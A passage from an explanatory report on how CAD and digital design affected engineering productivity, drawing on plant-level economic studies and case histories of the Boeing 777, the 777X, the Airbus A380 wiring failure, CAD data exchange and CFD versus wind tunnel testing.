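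Specialisation may also have reduced productivity. More than 60% of the designers who did any three-dimensional modelling spent at least four-fifths of their time on it. This probably made them quicker, but supervisors then had to fit their work together with everyone else's and get each piece finished when the next person needed it. The designers doubted that their supervisors knew enough about the technology to do this.

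Productivity gains shrank between the team and the organisation mainly because of support and management. A department with CAD needed programmers, maintenance staff, trainers and people to allocate the workstations, roles that drawing offices had not had. If the aerospace company had needed 100 such staff, a number chosen only for illustration, the 40% gain would have fallen to about 30% after allowing for the heavy users' waiting time.

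In a 1991 survey that Harris cites, Liker and colleagues found that none of the companies sampled had made major changes to their organisational design when they introduced CAD. The companies typically replaced their tools but kept their structure and management. Designers consistently underused the advanced features, which promised the largest gains. Earlier studies of other firms had found that designers had almost no say in choosing the system and received only short introductory courses.

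Vendors had already warned customers that they would need to change their working procedures. By 1982 IBM's policy was to meet a customer's senior managers before installing a system and insist that they settle these changes in detail, including how the office would release finished drawings.

Harris's explanation is plausible, but he did not test it. His study recorded 3,929 comments from designers about the system and did not measure the output of teams or of the department. He presented his conclusions as hypotheses and asked for studies that would track productivity at all three levels over several years. The figures for workstations and waiting time are firmer evidence than the rest, because the loss they show can be explained without a theory of communication.

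### Plants with more technology were more productive

Economists at the Census Bureau could measure output, though only for whole plants. McGuckin and colleagues matched the 1988 and 1993 technology surveys to census records of each plant's production, and estimated an equation of this form:

ln(P) = b0 + b1·ln(K/L) + b2·T + controls + m

P is value added per employee, K/L is capital per employee, and T is the number of technologies the plant used out of the 17 on the survey's list. The controls include the plant's size, age, industry, region and share of skilled workers. The term m stands for lasting differences between plants that are not recorded in the data, such as management quality.

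The table compares the productivity of plants in each group with that of similar plants that used none of the 17 technologies. The percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates.

| Technologies in use | 1988 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6% higher | 5% higher |
| 3 to 5 | 10% higher | 9% higher |
| 6 to 12 | 14% higher | 13% higher |
| 13 to 17 | 24% higher | 26% higher |

The pattern was almost the same in both years, in samples of more than 6,000 plants. CAD was the most widely used technology on the list in 1993, but the list also includes robots, lasers and factory networks, so none of these premiums can be attributed to CAD alone. The closest estimate for CAD itself comes from the 1993 survey, which counted design and engineering workstations. A plant with one more workstation for every ten employees was about 1.5% more productive, after allowing for the number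 of technologies it used, though the estimate was significant only at the 90% level.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the technology from the quality of the plants that bought it. If well-managed plants buy more equipment and would be more productive anyway, b2 will be too high.

### Plants that added technology did not grow faster

McGuckin and colleagues therefore related changes in productivity to changes in technology at the 1,708 plants that had answered both surveys. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as good management, that is the same at both dates. The productivity figures were for 1987 and 1992, the census years closest to the surveys.

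They sorted the plants into the groups in the table, with one more for plants that used no listed technology. Productivity rose by an average of 11.2% at plants that moved up at least one group, 11.4% at those that stayed in the same group and 13.6% at those that moved down. It grew fastest, by 21.1%, at plants that used none of the technologies in either survey. In the equation, each additional technology went with a rise of only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Changes in technology, capital and skills together explained almost none of the differences in growth.

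This raw comparison is biased against adopters, because plants with low productivity tend to catch up whatever they buy. When the economists allowed for each plant's starting productivity and starting number of technologies, each added technology was associated with 0.7% more growth, significant at the 90% level. That is about half the 1.5% per technology they had found by comparing plants in a single year. They concluded that technology probably did raise productivity somewhat, but that the pattern arose mainly because good performers were more likely to adopt. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found the same tendency in Spain between 1990 and 2016, where firms with higher output and labour productivity were more likely to adopt robots.

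Survey errors weaken that conclusion, because plants reported some additions and removals that never happened. If half of the variation in reported changes was error, the standard statistical correction would roughly double the estimate to 1.4% per technology, close to the figure from comparing plants in a single year. Nobody knows how large the errors were, so the data are compatible with both a small effect and one about twice as large.

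Some of the turnover was probably real. A third of the plants used fewer technologies in 1993 than in 1988. McGuckin and colleagues grouped plants by the number of technologies they used, and estimated that a plant with 6 to 12 in 1988 had a 53% chance of dropping to a lower group by 1993. For a plant with 13 or more, the chance was 92%. They suggest that plants tried a technology and then decided whether to buy more of it or give it up. A plant that was still experimenting would have paid for equipment and training without knowing how to benefit from them.

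The gains may also have come later than the study could detect. Among plants with equal productivity at the start, those that already used between 6 and 12 technologies in 1988 grew about 16% more by the second date than those that used none, and those with 13 or more grew about 22% more. This pattern fits a productivity J-curve in which the early adopters had already been through the dip, but it would also fit if they were simply better plants. The economists tried to distinguish the two explanations by adding to their analysis the share of a plant's technologies that it had used for more than five years, but this had no significant effect on productivity or its growth. The test was weak because respondents often misremembered the dates.

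### What new machines did in valve factories

One way around these problems is to study a single industry and measure how long particular jobs take. *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2004) did this for American makers of valves, which control the flow of liquid or gas through pipes. The researchers visited five plants to learn how the work was done, then surveyed the industry by telephone in 2002 and early 2003. Of an estimated 416 plants with more than 20 employees, 212 took part.

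For the product it had made most over the previous five years, each plant looked up and reported how long it took in 1997 and 2002 to set up the machines, cut the metal and inspect the result. On average, setup time fell by 68%, cutting time by 37% and inspection time by 33%. The paper's later calculations treat these figures as changes in logarithms, in which case the ordinary percentages are about 49%, 31% and 28%. A few very large improvements pulled the averages up. In the sample behind the main estimates, the median plant cut setup time by about 36% and cutting time by 17%, and did not change its inspection time.

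The economists then asked whether the plants that bought new equipment were the ones that got faster. They judged the quality of a plant's CNC machines by how many it needed to make its main product, since a newer machine can do several jobs that used to need separate ones. One plant made a typical product on seven machines in 1980 and two in 2002. Plants that reduced the number typically did so by 1.7 machines, which the estimates link to a fall of about 34% in setup time and 21% in cutting time.

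Good management is a less convincing explanation here than in the Census study. Each plant is compared with itself, on the same product, and the gains appeared only in the stages where the new equipment worked. New CNC machines went with shorter setup and cutting times, while automatic sensors went with shorter inspection times and had no effect on setup or cutting. A well-run plant should have improved at all three stages. Better engineering that accompanied the new machines could still account for part of the gain.

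Bartel and colleagues also caution that their results apply to plants that bought the equipment, which may have had the most to gain from it. They found no sign that makers of customised valves had been more likely to buy new CNC machines, but only 59 plants had supplied the information needed to check.

Plants that introduced technical training programmes cut their setup and cutting times further than would be expected from new machines alone, while plants that introduced work teams did not. Plants also tended to adopt new CNC machines and new personnel practices together. These findings are better evidence for complementary changes than the interviews in drawing offices, because they come from recorded production times at many plants.

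The results provide much less evidence about CAD, because the survey had no question about how long design work took. Nearly three-quarters of the valve plants had three-dimensional CAD by 2002, and 39% had adopted it since 1997. The share of orders filled straight from the catalogue, with no change to the design, fell at 24.5% of plants and rose at 13%. Plants that had adopted three-dimensional CAD were more likely to report a fall, meaning that more of their orders were for valves designed for a particular customer.

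The economists note that CAD could have had the opposite effect, because it can turn a design into simple machine instructions that a factory elsewhere could follow. Managers told them that production of standard valves was moving to low-wage countries and that American plants were relying on customised work to compete. Some plants may therefore have chosen that strategy first and bought CAD to carry it out. Either way, the benefit was products that the plant could not easily have offered before, which drafting ratios and machining times would not measure.

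A follow-up study, *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009), included British valve plants. It found that new equipment had a virtually identical effect on production efficiency in the two countries, and that plants in both had moved towards customised products. The American result is therefore unlikely to be specific to the United States, though it could still be specific to the valve industry.

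### Evidence from a subsidy programme

Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, took a different approach to the problem that good firms adopt first. They studied a Finnish subsidy programme that caused manufacturing firms to sharply increase their investment in technology. Employment rose, and the workforce's mix of skills did not change. Because the subsidy prompted the investment, the firms' existing success is less likely to explain these results.

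Their estimate covers advanced technologies as a group, not CAD or CAE separately. It differs from what happened in the valve factories. American plants that bought new CNC machines between 1997 and 2002 added an average of one CNC operator each and lost 14 other production workers, according to Bartel and colleagues. Their managers also said programming and problem-solving skills had become more important for the remaining operators.

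## The Boeing 777: a new design process along with new software

The companies in Liker's 1991 survey had bought CAD without changing how they were organised. At about the same time, Boeing was changing both its software and its organisation. It designed the 777, a large twin-engine airliner, entirely on computers, and used mixed teams instead of separate departments that worked in sequence. The company reported far fewer late changes than on its previous new airliner. Its figures do not show how much of this reduction was due to the software, and its later airliners took much longer to develop.

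### Three decades from first use

Boeing began using computers in design early. *A Possible First Use of CAM/CAD* covers the company's work from about 1956 to 1965, when it used CAD mainly to find better ways of building the 727. In 1964 William Fetter, a Boeing art director, supervised a program that drew a three-dimensional human figure for studying cockpit layouts (History of Information, *William Fetter First Uses a Computer to Create Three-Dimensional Images*). *Developing and Using CAD/CAM/CAE Systems in Boeing* (Kasik, 2024) describes the modelling and manufacturing programs that the company wrote itself. By July 1984 Boeing was using geometric modelling both to design airliners and to make their parts on numerically controlled machines, according to material it sent to a computer museum in Boston (Boeing, 1984).

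Boeing had not defined a whole airliner digitally before the 777. About four years earlier, it tried digital definition in small pilot projects, including one for the hydraulic tubing in the tail of the 747-400, according to Wolf Glende, the 777's chief engineer for systems, in *The Boeing 777* (1997). The 777 launched in October 1990, roughly 25 to 34 years after Boeing's first CAD work, depending on which part of the 727 work counts as the start. Going from the pilot projects to a whole aircraft took only about four of those years.

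### Why Boeing changed the process

Boeing's data from earlier programmes showed that many engineering changes came from parts that clashed or did not fit together in the factory. A change costs more the later it comes, because by then the company has made tools, ordered material and perhaps built aircraft. The old process encouraged late changes because one group designed the structure of a section and then passed it to the next group, which had to fit pipes and wiring into whatever space was left. Boeing aimed to halve change, error and rework on the 777. It also planned to do without a prototype, so it had fewer chances to find mistakes before production.

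### From rough layout to released part

Boeing standardised on Dassault's CATIA software and ran it on about 2,200 workstations linked to eight mainframes in the Seattle area. The network also reached Japan, Wichita and Philadelphia. About 4,500 engineers worked on the 777, so there was roughly one workstation for every two engineers, compared with one for every five designers at the aerospace company that Harris studied.

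An engineer began by modeling a part in a private working file as a simple envelope marking the space it would need. Every model used coordinates for the whole aircraft, so models by different people appeared in the right places when opened together. The engineer refined the model through five degrees of detail, the last good enough to manufacture from, and shared it with colleagues often along the way.

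Boeing called the next step digital preassembly. Designers loaded the neighbouring parts and checked for interference, meaning places where two solid models occupied the same space. They were responsible for these checks and for acting on comments from other groups. Tool designers and manufacturing planners could open the same models to look for other problems, such as a bolt that a mechanic could not reach.

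A separate group called Zone Management reviewed one volume of the aircraft at a time, with structures, systems and manufacturing staff present. It held five formal reviews during the two-year design phase and smaller ones in between. From 1991 reviewers could use FlyThru, viewing software from a Boeing research project. It could display up to 1,500 models containing 15,000 solids and let engineers move through them at high speed, according to *The BOEING 777 - concurrent engineering and digital pre-assembly*.

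Engineers released a part to manufacturing as a package containing the solid model, a two-dimensional drawing and a list of materials. Some of the roughly 90,000 packages also had flat patterns for sheet metal or wireframe models for other users. Drawings remained part of the data even though IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995) called the 777 a "paperless" airliner.

Boeing built one physical mock-up, of the nose, to verify that digital preassembly worked. The engineers had already moved a computer-generated human figure around the digital version to see whether a person could reach the equipment. They used the mock-up to confirm that airline crews could move as easily as the figure had.

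### The design/build teams

The 777 program had 238 design/build teams at the peak. Each was responsible for the parts, production plans and tools for one area of the aircraft, and had one leader from engineering and one from manufacturing. Members also came from purchasing, quality assurance, finance and customer support, and often from suppliers and airlines. Full-time members sat together.

Boeing wanted production and maintenance staff to raise any objections to a design before its release. Glende writes that teamwork did not come naturally, and that people slipped back into individual habits without training and constant reinforcement.

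### What Boeing reported

The 777 had about 60% to 90% fewer changes and fit problems than the 767, depending on the category. On a typical 777, four or five of roughly 1,700 hydraulic lines did not fit and needed rework, compared with hundreds on an aircraft designed without digital models.

At first, Boeing's engineers needed about 60% more effort to produce a digital dataset than the equivalent two-dimensional drawing. Computers sometimes took minutes to respond, and engineers had to produce several unlinked models of the same part for different users, so a change to one did not carry over to the others. By 1997 the extra effort had fallen to less than 10%. Some suppliers also could not use digital data in their own manufacturing, the obstacle that INPUT's respondents had foreseen in 1981. Airbus later had a related problem inside its own company on the A380.

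Glende projected that the 777 programme would cost 15% to 20% less than it would have under the old process, even though one-time costs were higher. A simple calculation shows how much this assumes about the old process. Let S be the saving, c the rise in one-time costs, both as shares of the old programme cost, and d the proportion of change and rework that Boeing eliminated. If the whole saving came from avoiding change and rework, they must have made up this share of the old cost:

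w = (S + c) / d

Even with c at zero, w is 17% for a 15% saving and a 90% reduction, and 33% for a 20% saving and a 60% reduction. Change, error and rework would therefore have accounted for between a sixth and a third of the cost of an airliner programme, and more if one-time costs rose much. That is possible, since Glende counts scrap, retooling, inventory, warranty claims and modifications to delivered aircraft. But an engineer who had helped to run the programme projected the saving for 300 aircraft when Boeing had delivered 95.

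In IEEE Spectrum, the journalist Guy Norris reported that CATIA helped Boeing eliminate 65% of change errors and rework, 15 percentage points more than its target. He did not say how the reduction was measured, and the figure probably came from Boeing too, so it is weak confirmation. He put the development cost at more than $4 billion but gave no original budget to compare it with.

Boeing did not cut back on physical testing. It broke a full-size airframe to find the margin in the wing, and put another through three lifetimes of simulated flights to test for fatigue. It also built a $370 million laboratory where engineers ran the aircraft's systems together and simulated flights before the first aircraft was assembled. The version with Pratt & Whitney engines then made almost 1,600 test flights over nearly a year, including a 1,000-flight programme to win approval for extended operations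 (ETOPS), which allow a twin-engine aircraft to fly routes up to three hours from an airport. Earlier models had needed two years in service before they could get this approval. Digital preassembly replaced most of the mock-ups, which only show whether parts fit and whether people can reach them.

### Software or teams

The fall in hydraulic rework seems to have come from the software. Whether a pipe fits is a question of geometry, and engineers with paper drawings would have struggled to check 1,700 lines against everything around them, even if they sat together. Rejections of parts that were hard to make also fell sharply, but Glende credits this to the teams, whose manufacturing staff could warn early on that a design would cause trouble.

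He describes the teams as "absolutely essential" and digital definition as "critical to meeting cost goals", and the two probably depended on each other. A review with people from six departments works better if everyone can see the same model. Glende says that reviews using FlyThru became the main way to make sure departments communicated, which suggests that part of the teams' benefit came through the software. The extra gain from using both, which Åstebro and colleagues call v in their work on CAD and CNC, was probably positive, but we can't measure it from the 777.

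Separating the effects of the new process and the new software would require a comparable aircraft designed with only one of them. The pilot project on the 747-400's tubing came before the design/build teams, but Glende gives no results for it. The 737 Next Generation and the 777-300 used both changes. Each of their teams covered a volume of the aircraft instead of a function, which made it easier to fit everything into the space but harder to make each system work across the whole aircraft.

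The comparison with the 767, which Boeing had designed more than a decade earlier, also reflects other changes. For the 777, Boeing brought in airlines to help settle the requirements, spent almost $1.5 billion on doubling its assembly plant at Everett, and installed new automated machinery there. Late requirements and missing data still caused rework, and engineers sometimes spent many hours refining an installation and then had to start again.

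### Whether the gain lasted

If digital definition had made airliners quicker to develop, the programmes that followed should have been at least as fast.

| Aircraft | Launch | First flight | Entry into service | Years from launch to flight | Years from flight to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | July 1978 | September 1981 | September 1982 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 777 | October 1990 | June 1994 | June 1995 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
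| 787 | April 2004 | December 2009 | October 2011 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 777X | November 2013 | January 2020 | 2027 at the earliest | 6.2 | about 7 or more |

The 777 took about half a year longer than the 767 to reach its first flight, though it was a larger aircraft with new electronic flight controls. Boeing aimed to reduce cost and rework, and neither Glende nor Norris claims that the 777 was faster to design.

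The 787 used more digital design than the 777. Machine Design's *Boeing plans virtual everything before 7E7 rollout* described a plan to model every component in three dimensions and assemble the aircraft several times in virtual factories before the first one appeared in 2008. Design News called the 777 the dress rehearsal for this. Boeing also shared the design work and financial risk with more than 40 partners, and made most of the fuselage and wings from carbon-fibre composites. Some partners delivered unfinished sections, a problem that Boeing could not predict by checking in a solid model whether the sections would fit. Fasteners ran short, and a structural test in 2009 showed that the joint between wing and fuselage needed reinforcing. The aircraft entered service more than three years late.

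The 777X is a development of the 777 with new engines and a new composite wing. In October 2025 Boeing (2025) moved the first delivery to 2027, which would be seven years later than planned, according to the German aviation site aero.de in *Boeing: 777X-Zulassung in entscheidender Phase* (2026). Boeing also took a $4.9 billion charge, bringing total charges for the programme to about $15 billion, according to Air Data News.

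More than half of the 777X's development time so far has come after its first flight. AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* reported that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the 2025 delay on slow authorisation of test flights by the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and not on technical faults. The FAA had become stricter with Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Slow authorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Boeing grounded its test aircraft in August 2024 after finding cracks in parts that connect the engines to the wings.

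In the second quarter of 2026 the FAA approved a further stage of certification flights, according to Boeing (2026). In September Ortberg said that some tests might slip into 2027, according to aero.de's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). In October Boeing still expected a first delivery in 2027, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026). In November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. Emirates does not expect its first aircraft until the end of 2027, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*.

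The engine is another cause. GE Aerospace found in testing that a seal joining the front and rear sections was less durable than expected, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry* (2026). The company redesigned the seal and was waiting in September for the FAA to certify the new one. It said that Boeing could continue its current certification work with the old seal and that the problem would not delay entry into service. Better checks on whether parts fit would not have revealed the durability problem.

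Boeing has meanwhile built 777-9s that it cannot yet deliver and must now modify. Emirates plans to refuse its first ten, according to Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s*. Boeing designed the 777's process to avoid changes to finished aircraft, but that process can prevent only changes that engineers could have identified from the models before release. Flight testing that continues for years after production starts can lead to others.

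## The Airbus A380: incompatible design software and the cost of exchanging data

Boeing put the 777's designers on one shared system. Airbus did not manage this on the A380, the double-deck airliner it launched about ten years later. Its French and German sites designed electrical wiring with different software, and many wires did not fit when workers installed them. The first aircraft reached its customer in October 2007, about a year and a half late. The different software helps explain the wiring errors, but not why Airbus took so long to act.

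### Why the wires did not fit

Airbus built the nose and central fuselage in France, the front and rear fuselage in Hamburg, the wings in Wales and the tail in Spain. Workers in Toulouse joined the sections, and each aircraft then flew to Hamburg for its cabin and paint. In a speech published by FlightGlobal (2006), Airbus's chief executive, Christian Streiff, said the A380 had 530 kilometres of cable, 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. He called the wiring twice as complex as that of the next-largest Airbus.

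Much of the wiring is installed as harnesses, which are bundles of wires that a workshop cuts to length and fits with connectors beforehand. Designers work out the lengths by routing each harness through a digital mock-up, a three-dimensional model of the whole aircraft. If the mock-up has a bracket in the wrong place, the harness may be the wrong length, and nobody will know until a worker tries to connect it.

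Tom Williams, Airbus's head of programmes, described such errors in AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006). Brackets did not fit where the mock-up put them, and some spaces it showed as open had walls in them. The models also handled aluminium wire badly. Bending shortens aluminium wire more than copper, and the A380 had a lot of it, so a cable laid from the front of the aircraft could be half a metre short at the back. Other wires were too thick to make the bends in the design, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006).

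Wiring each aircraft was taking nearly six months instead of the two Airbus had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*. Sections arrived in Toulouse with incomplete wiring, and workers had to finish it out of sequence, sometimes behind air-conditioning ducts. They also had to enter every change in the production records and the design model.

### Delays and costs

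Williams said that Airbus first identified the bottlenecks in spring 2005, around the time of the A380's first flight. By March 2006 aircraft were three to four months late in reaching the point where workers first switch on the electricity. Noël Forgeard, who had run Airbus until 2005 and was now co-chief executive of its parent company, EADS, told French deputies in June that managers had expected to make up the time and had first told him on 11 April that deliveries would be late (minutes in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 74*, 2006). He had a reason to give a late date, because he had exercised share options in March. The French market regulator later cleared him of insider dealing.

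EADS told investors about the delay on 13 June. In October Airbus admitted it had underestimated the remaining work, and cut the schedule again. The table combines Streiff's figures with those FlightGlobal published in June.

| Year | Deliveries planned before June 2006 | Plan of June 2006 | Plan of October 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007 | 20–25 | 9 | 1 |
| 2008 | 35 | 26–30 | 13 |
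| 2009 | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 102–107 | 76–80 | 39 |

Airbus now expected to deliver a little over a third of the aircraft it had planned for those four years. The French Senate report *La situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (Le Grand and Ries, 2007) gives somewhat different figures for the earlier plans and puts the average delay at two years.

The cost estimates rose with the delays. In June, EADS's *Revised Airbus A380 delivery schedule* (2006) forecast that operating profit would be about €500 million a year lower from 2007 to 2010, or €2 billion in total. By November the estimate was €4.8 billion for 2006 to 2010, plus a €6.3 billion drain on cash. Louis Gallois, who had replaced Streiff, gave deputies these figures, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 12* (2006). One deputy divided the €4.8 billion into €2 billion of extra costs and €2.8 billion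 of penalties owed to customers. Gallois expected to recover some of the lost profit after 2010, but not the penalties.

EADS's total operating profit fell from €2,852 million in 2005 to €399 million in 2006. This drop is a poor measure of the wiring failure's cost, because EADS (2007) attributed it partly to charges for another airliner, the A350, and higher research spending.

### Which software each site used

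The usual explanation is that the sites used different versions of CATIA. Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* says that Germany and Spain used version 4 while France and Britain used version 5, and that Hamburg's engineers could not add their wiring changes to the mock-up in France. The Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* similarly described older software in Hamburg and newer software in Toulouse.

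Streiff's remedy does not fit this account. He told staff that Airbus was installing proven tools at all the A380 sites, and he named CATIA V4, CIRCE and GILDA. Hamburg would not have needed V4 installed if it had already been designing its wiring in V4, and V4 would have been an odd common standard if Toulouse had moved on to V5.

*Not many people get a chance to make a $2 Billion mistake* (Horning, 2006) includes a long quotation from an *International Herald Tribune* report that fits better. According to the report, French sites had used CATIA and CIRCE since the early 1990s, while Hamburg kept an older program from the American company Computervision that could produce only two-dimensional drawings. This may also be why *The Seattle Times* wrongly described CATIA V4 as two-dimensional.

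Different departments may have used different versions, so both accounts could be partly right. But the main difficulty was probably that Hamburg was moving from drawings to three-dimensional models during the project. In its October announcement, reproduced in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), Airbus blamed the late introduction of the digital mock-up and said that its users were still learning. Designers at the aerospace company Harris studied had needed about nine months to become proficient in CAD, and Hamburg's designers had to learn while the aircraft was changing.

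### Software and the other explanations

Comparing the aircraft's sections supports the software explanation. Streiff said the weak link was wiring in the front and rear fuselage, the sections from Hamburg, and he mentioned no comparable trouble with the French sections. However, Hamburg's sections probably held more of the cabin wiring that varies between airlines, so they may have been harder to wire with any software.

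Late changes were another cause. Andreas Fehring, who took charge of moving the A380 into production, told Kingsley-Jones that bench tests, flight tests and customers' requirements had led to far more changes than expected. Airbus was also customising aircraft while trying to speed up production. Le Grand and Ries concluded that Hamburg's engineers could not use the three-dimensional software fast enough to keep up. The number of changes and the engineers' unfamiliarity with the software made each other's effects worse.

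The aluminium wires are a different problem. If nobody had entered the right allowance for bends, using the same program at every site would still have produced the wrong lengths. Airbus needed to check the model by bending real wire and measuring it.

National divisions help explain why Airbus had not standardised its software. Gallois told deputies that the four national companies behind Airbus had merged legally but not in their industrial processes. He said the governments had wanted this because each wanted a guaranteed share of production. According to the report that Horning quotes, the A380's programme head tried as early as 2001 to persuade managers in Hamburg to adopt the French software. Williams said the German engineers felt a French solution was being imposed on them. Others said many engineers in Hamburg supported the change but got too little help from headquarters in Toulouse.

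Managers made the failure more expensive by recognising it late. In 2004 Airbus was confident that all its sites were equipped to work on a shared mock-up. By June 2006 it had assembled 15 aircraft and started on sections for the 36th, although it had known about the bottlenecks for a year. Gallois said that proper industrial wiring could begin only with the 26th aircraft. Streiff blamed a management culture in which "truth was not brought to light". Forgeard blamed Hamburg's teams for not checking their designs against the rest of the aircraft. Arnaud Lagardère, a co-chairman of EADS, blamed Forgeard for being too busy seeking promotion. All three had reputations to protect, but the number of aircraft already built is strong evidence that the slow response mattered.

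The Census Bureau's surveys would have counted both Hamburg and Toulouse as CAD users. Measures of use at each site would also have missed the problem, because it arose when one site's work had to fit the other's. A site that chooses software for its own work has little reason to consider the cost of a mismatch elsewhere. Airbus incurred much of that cost in Toulouse.

Standardising took a long time even in a crisis. Streiff ordered common tools in July 2006, but *Big plane, big problems* (Schwartz, 2007) reported that the new systems would not be ready until the end of 2008. In the meantime, another 20 aircraft had to fly to Hamburg, where workers would rip out the ill-fitting wiring and replace it by hand. A team from several countries redesigned the mock-up for two fuselage sections, and Airbus combined Hamburg's engineering and manufacturing teams, according to AIN (2007). *Learning from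 a Drastic Failure* (Dörfler and Baumann, 2014) treats solving the problems that caused the failure and changing the organisation as separate challenges, and rewiring the finished aircraft addressed only the first.

### Why a model loses information

Before the delays, Airbus had tried to connect its sites' different systems. Machine Design's *Data management helps A380 take off on time* described software called Primes, which let an engineer see the whole A380 product structure whatever system the data came from. Displaying a part is much easier than transferring its model to another program in a form that users can edit.

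A CAD file from a parametric program usually records both a part's shape and the steps that built it, such as cutting a hole 10 millimetres from one edge. Other programs define and calculate these steps differently, so translation software usually passes on only the finished surfaces. The recipient gets the right shape but cannot move the hole by changing a dimension.

The shape can also be damaged in the transfer. Programs calculate the edge between two curved surfaces approximately, which leaves small gaps, and each program has its own limit on how large a gap it will treat as closed. If one program accepts gaps of up to 0.01 millimetres and exports a part with gaps of 0.005 millimetres, a program with a limit of 0.001 millimetres may open the part as loose surfaces instead of a solid. Someone then has to repair it before the program can calculate its volume or reliably check whether it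 collides with neighbouring parts.

Neutral formats, which are file types that many programs can read and write, reduce the number of translators needed. Linking n programs directly takes one translator in each direction for every pair, or n(n − 1) in total, while a neutral format takes 2n. For ten programs, that is 20 translators instead of 90.

The first widely used neutral format, IGES, appeared in the United States in 1980 and carries mainly curves, surfaces and drawings. Vendors supported different parts of it, so data could still go missing between two programs that could both nominally read IGES. STEP, an international standard first published in 1994, also carries solids and the position of each part in an assembly. Later versions added tolerances, the permitted errors in a part's dimensions, in a form that software can interpret. In ordinary use neither format carries the construction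 steps. An exported file in either format is a copy of the model at one moment, so the sender must replace it after every change.

### What poor exchange cost car suppliers

Car suppliers routinely face this problem because one supplier may work for several manufacturers that use different software. Brunnermeier and Martin (1999) estimated its cost in *Interoperability Cost Analysis of the U.S. Automotive Supply Chain*, a study for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They interviewed car makers, suppliers and toolmakers, then scaled up the answers to the whole industry.

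The researchers added up the costs of avoiding the problem (for example, by buying extra CAD systems), repairing or re-entering faulty files, and delays to new models. They also asked firms for an overall estimate of what poor data exchange cost them. Both methods gave about $1 billion a year, most of it for repairing and re-entering data. The researchers called this conservative because they could not put a figure on every cost. The estimate also depends on how well a limited number of firms could judge their own losses.

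American factories built about 13 million cars and trucks in 1999, so the cost was less than $80 per vehicle. At that price, a manufacturer could easily tolerate bad files for years. The A380's losses were much more concentrated, at €4.8 billion on a single programme.

### Why drawings survived

A supplier can read a drawing without owning the customer's software. Drawings also state the tolerances that an inspector checks, and they often form part of the contract. Early solid models described a part's shape but had no standard place for tolerances. In 2003 an American standard, ASME Y14.41, set out rules for attaching them to the model. This made it easier to use the model itself as the authoritative record of the part, a practice called model-based definition.

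The A380's definition still included about a million drawings in the early 2000s, although INPUT had forecast that files would replace most drawings by 1990. Suppliers that have neither the software nor the inspection equipment to work from a model still need a drawing. Many of them are small plants, which were also the slowest to adopt CAD. A manufacturer that switches to models before its suppliers do must keep producing drawings for them and make sure the drawings and models agree.

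## Computer simulation and wind tunnel testing at Boeing

Boeing's engineers used digital preassembly to check whether the 777's parts fitted together, and computational fluid dynamics (CFD) and wind tunnels to study how air would flow around them. Boeing tested 77 wings in the tunnel for the 767, designed around 1980, and 11 for the 787. Total wind tunnel testing fell much less, because most tunnel time goes on questions other than wing shape, and CFD still gives poor results for many of those.

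### From simple equations to fuller ones

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how air moves. No computer can solve them in full for an airliner, because turbulent air contains eddies so small that a grid fine enough to capture them would have too many cells. Each generation of CFD code has therefore solved a simplified version.

How much a code can safely leave out depends on three features of the flow. The boundary layer is the thin layer of air that friction slows next to the aircraft's skin. A shock wave is a sudden rise in pressure, which forms over an airliner's wing because the air there moves faster than sound. Separation happens when the boundary layer leaves the surface and breaks up into swirling flow. The table draws mainly on the history in *A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology* (Mani and Dorgan, 2023).

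| Method | What it leaves out | What it can predict | Use in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel methods | Friction and shock waves | Lift, away from the speed of sound | From the 1960s |
| Full potential, with a separate boundary-layer calculation | Swirl outside the boundary layer | Lift and drag at cruise | From the late 1970s |
| Euler | Friction | Shock waves and swirling flow | From the 1980s |
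| Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) | Individual eddies, which it averages | Attached flow and small separated regions | 1980s for specialists, 1990s for routine use |
| Large-eddy simulation | Only the smallest eddies | Large separated regions, at high cost | Still mainly research |

The full-potential method reached designers quickly. Two researchers published the algorithm in 1977, and Boeing added programs for the grid and the boundary layer. Boeing used the combined system as its main tool for designing the wing, body and engine housing together until the early 1990s.

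RANS codes took longer to come into regular use. By the early 1980s McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing later bought, had one that could compute the flow on a grid of 80,000 points in a day. For about another decade such codes were too slow and unreliable for design, so CFD specialists used them mostly to investigate risks and odd wind tunnel results. Engineers didn't run them regularly for cruise conditions until the 1990s and 2000s.

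People also had to accept the software. In *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?*, a 2010 article from the US Air Force's main ground-test centre, Kraft recalls that managers in the early 1970s had not grown up with simulation and were reluctant to back it. By the 1990s, its young enthusiasts had become middle managers. They promised too much, and simulation lost credibility when the savings did not appear.

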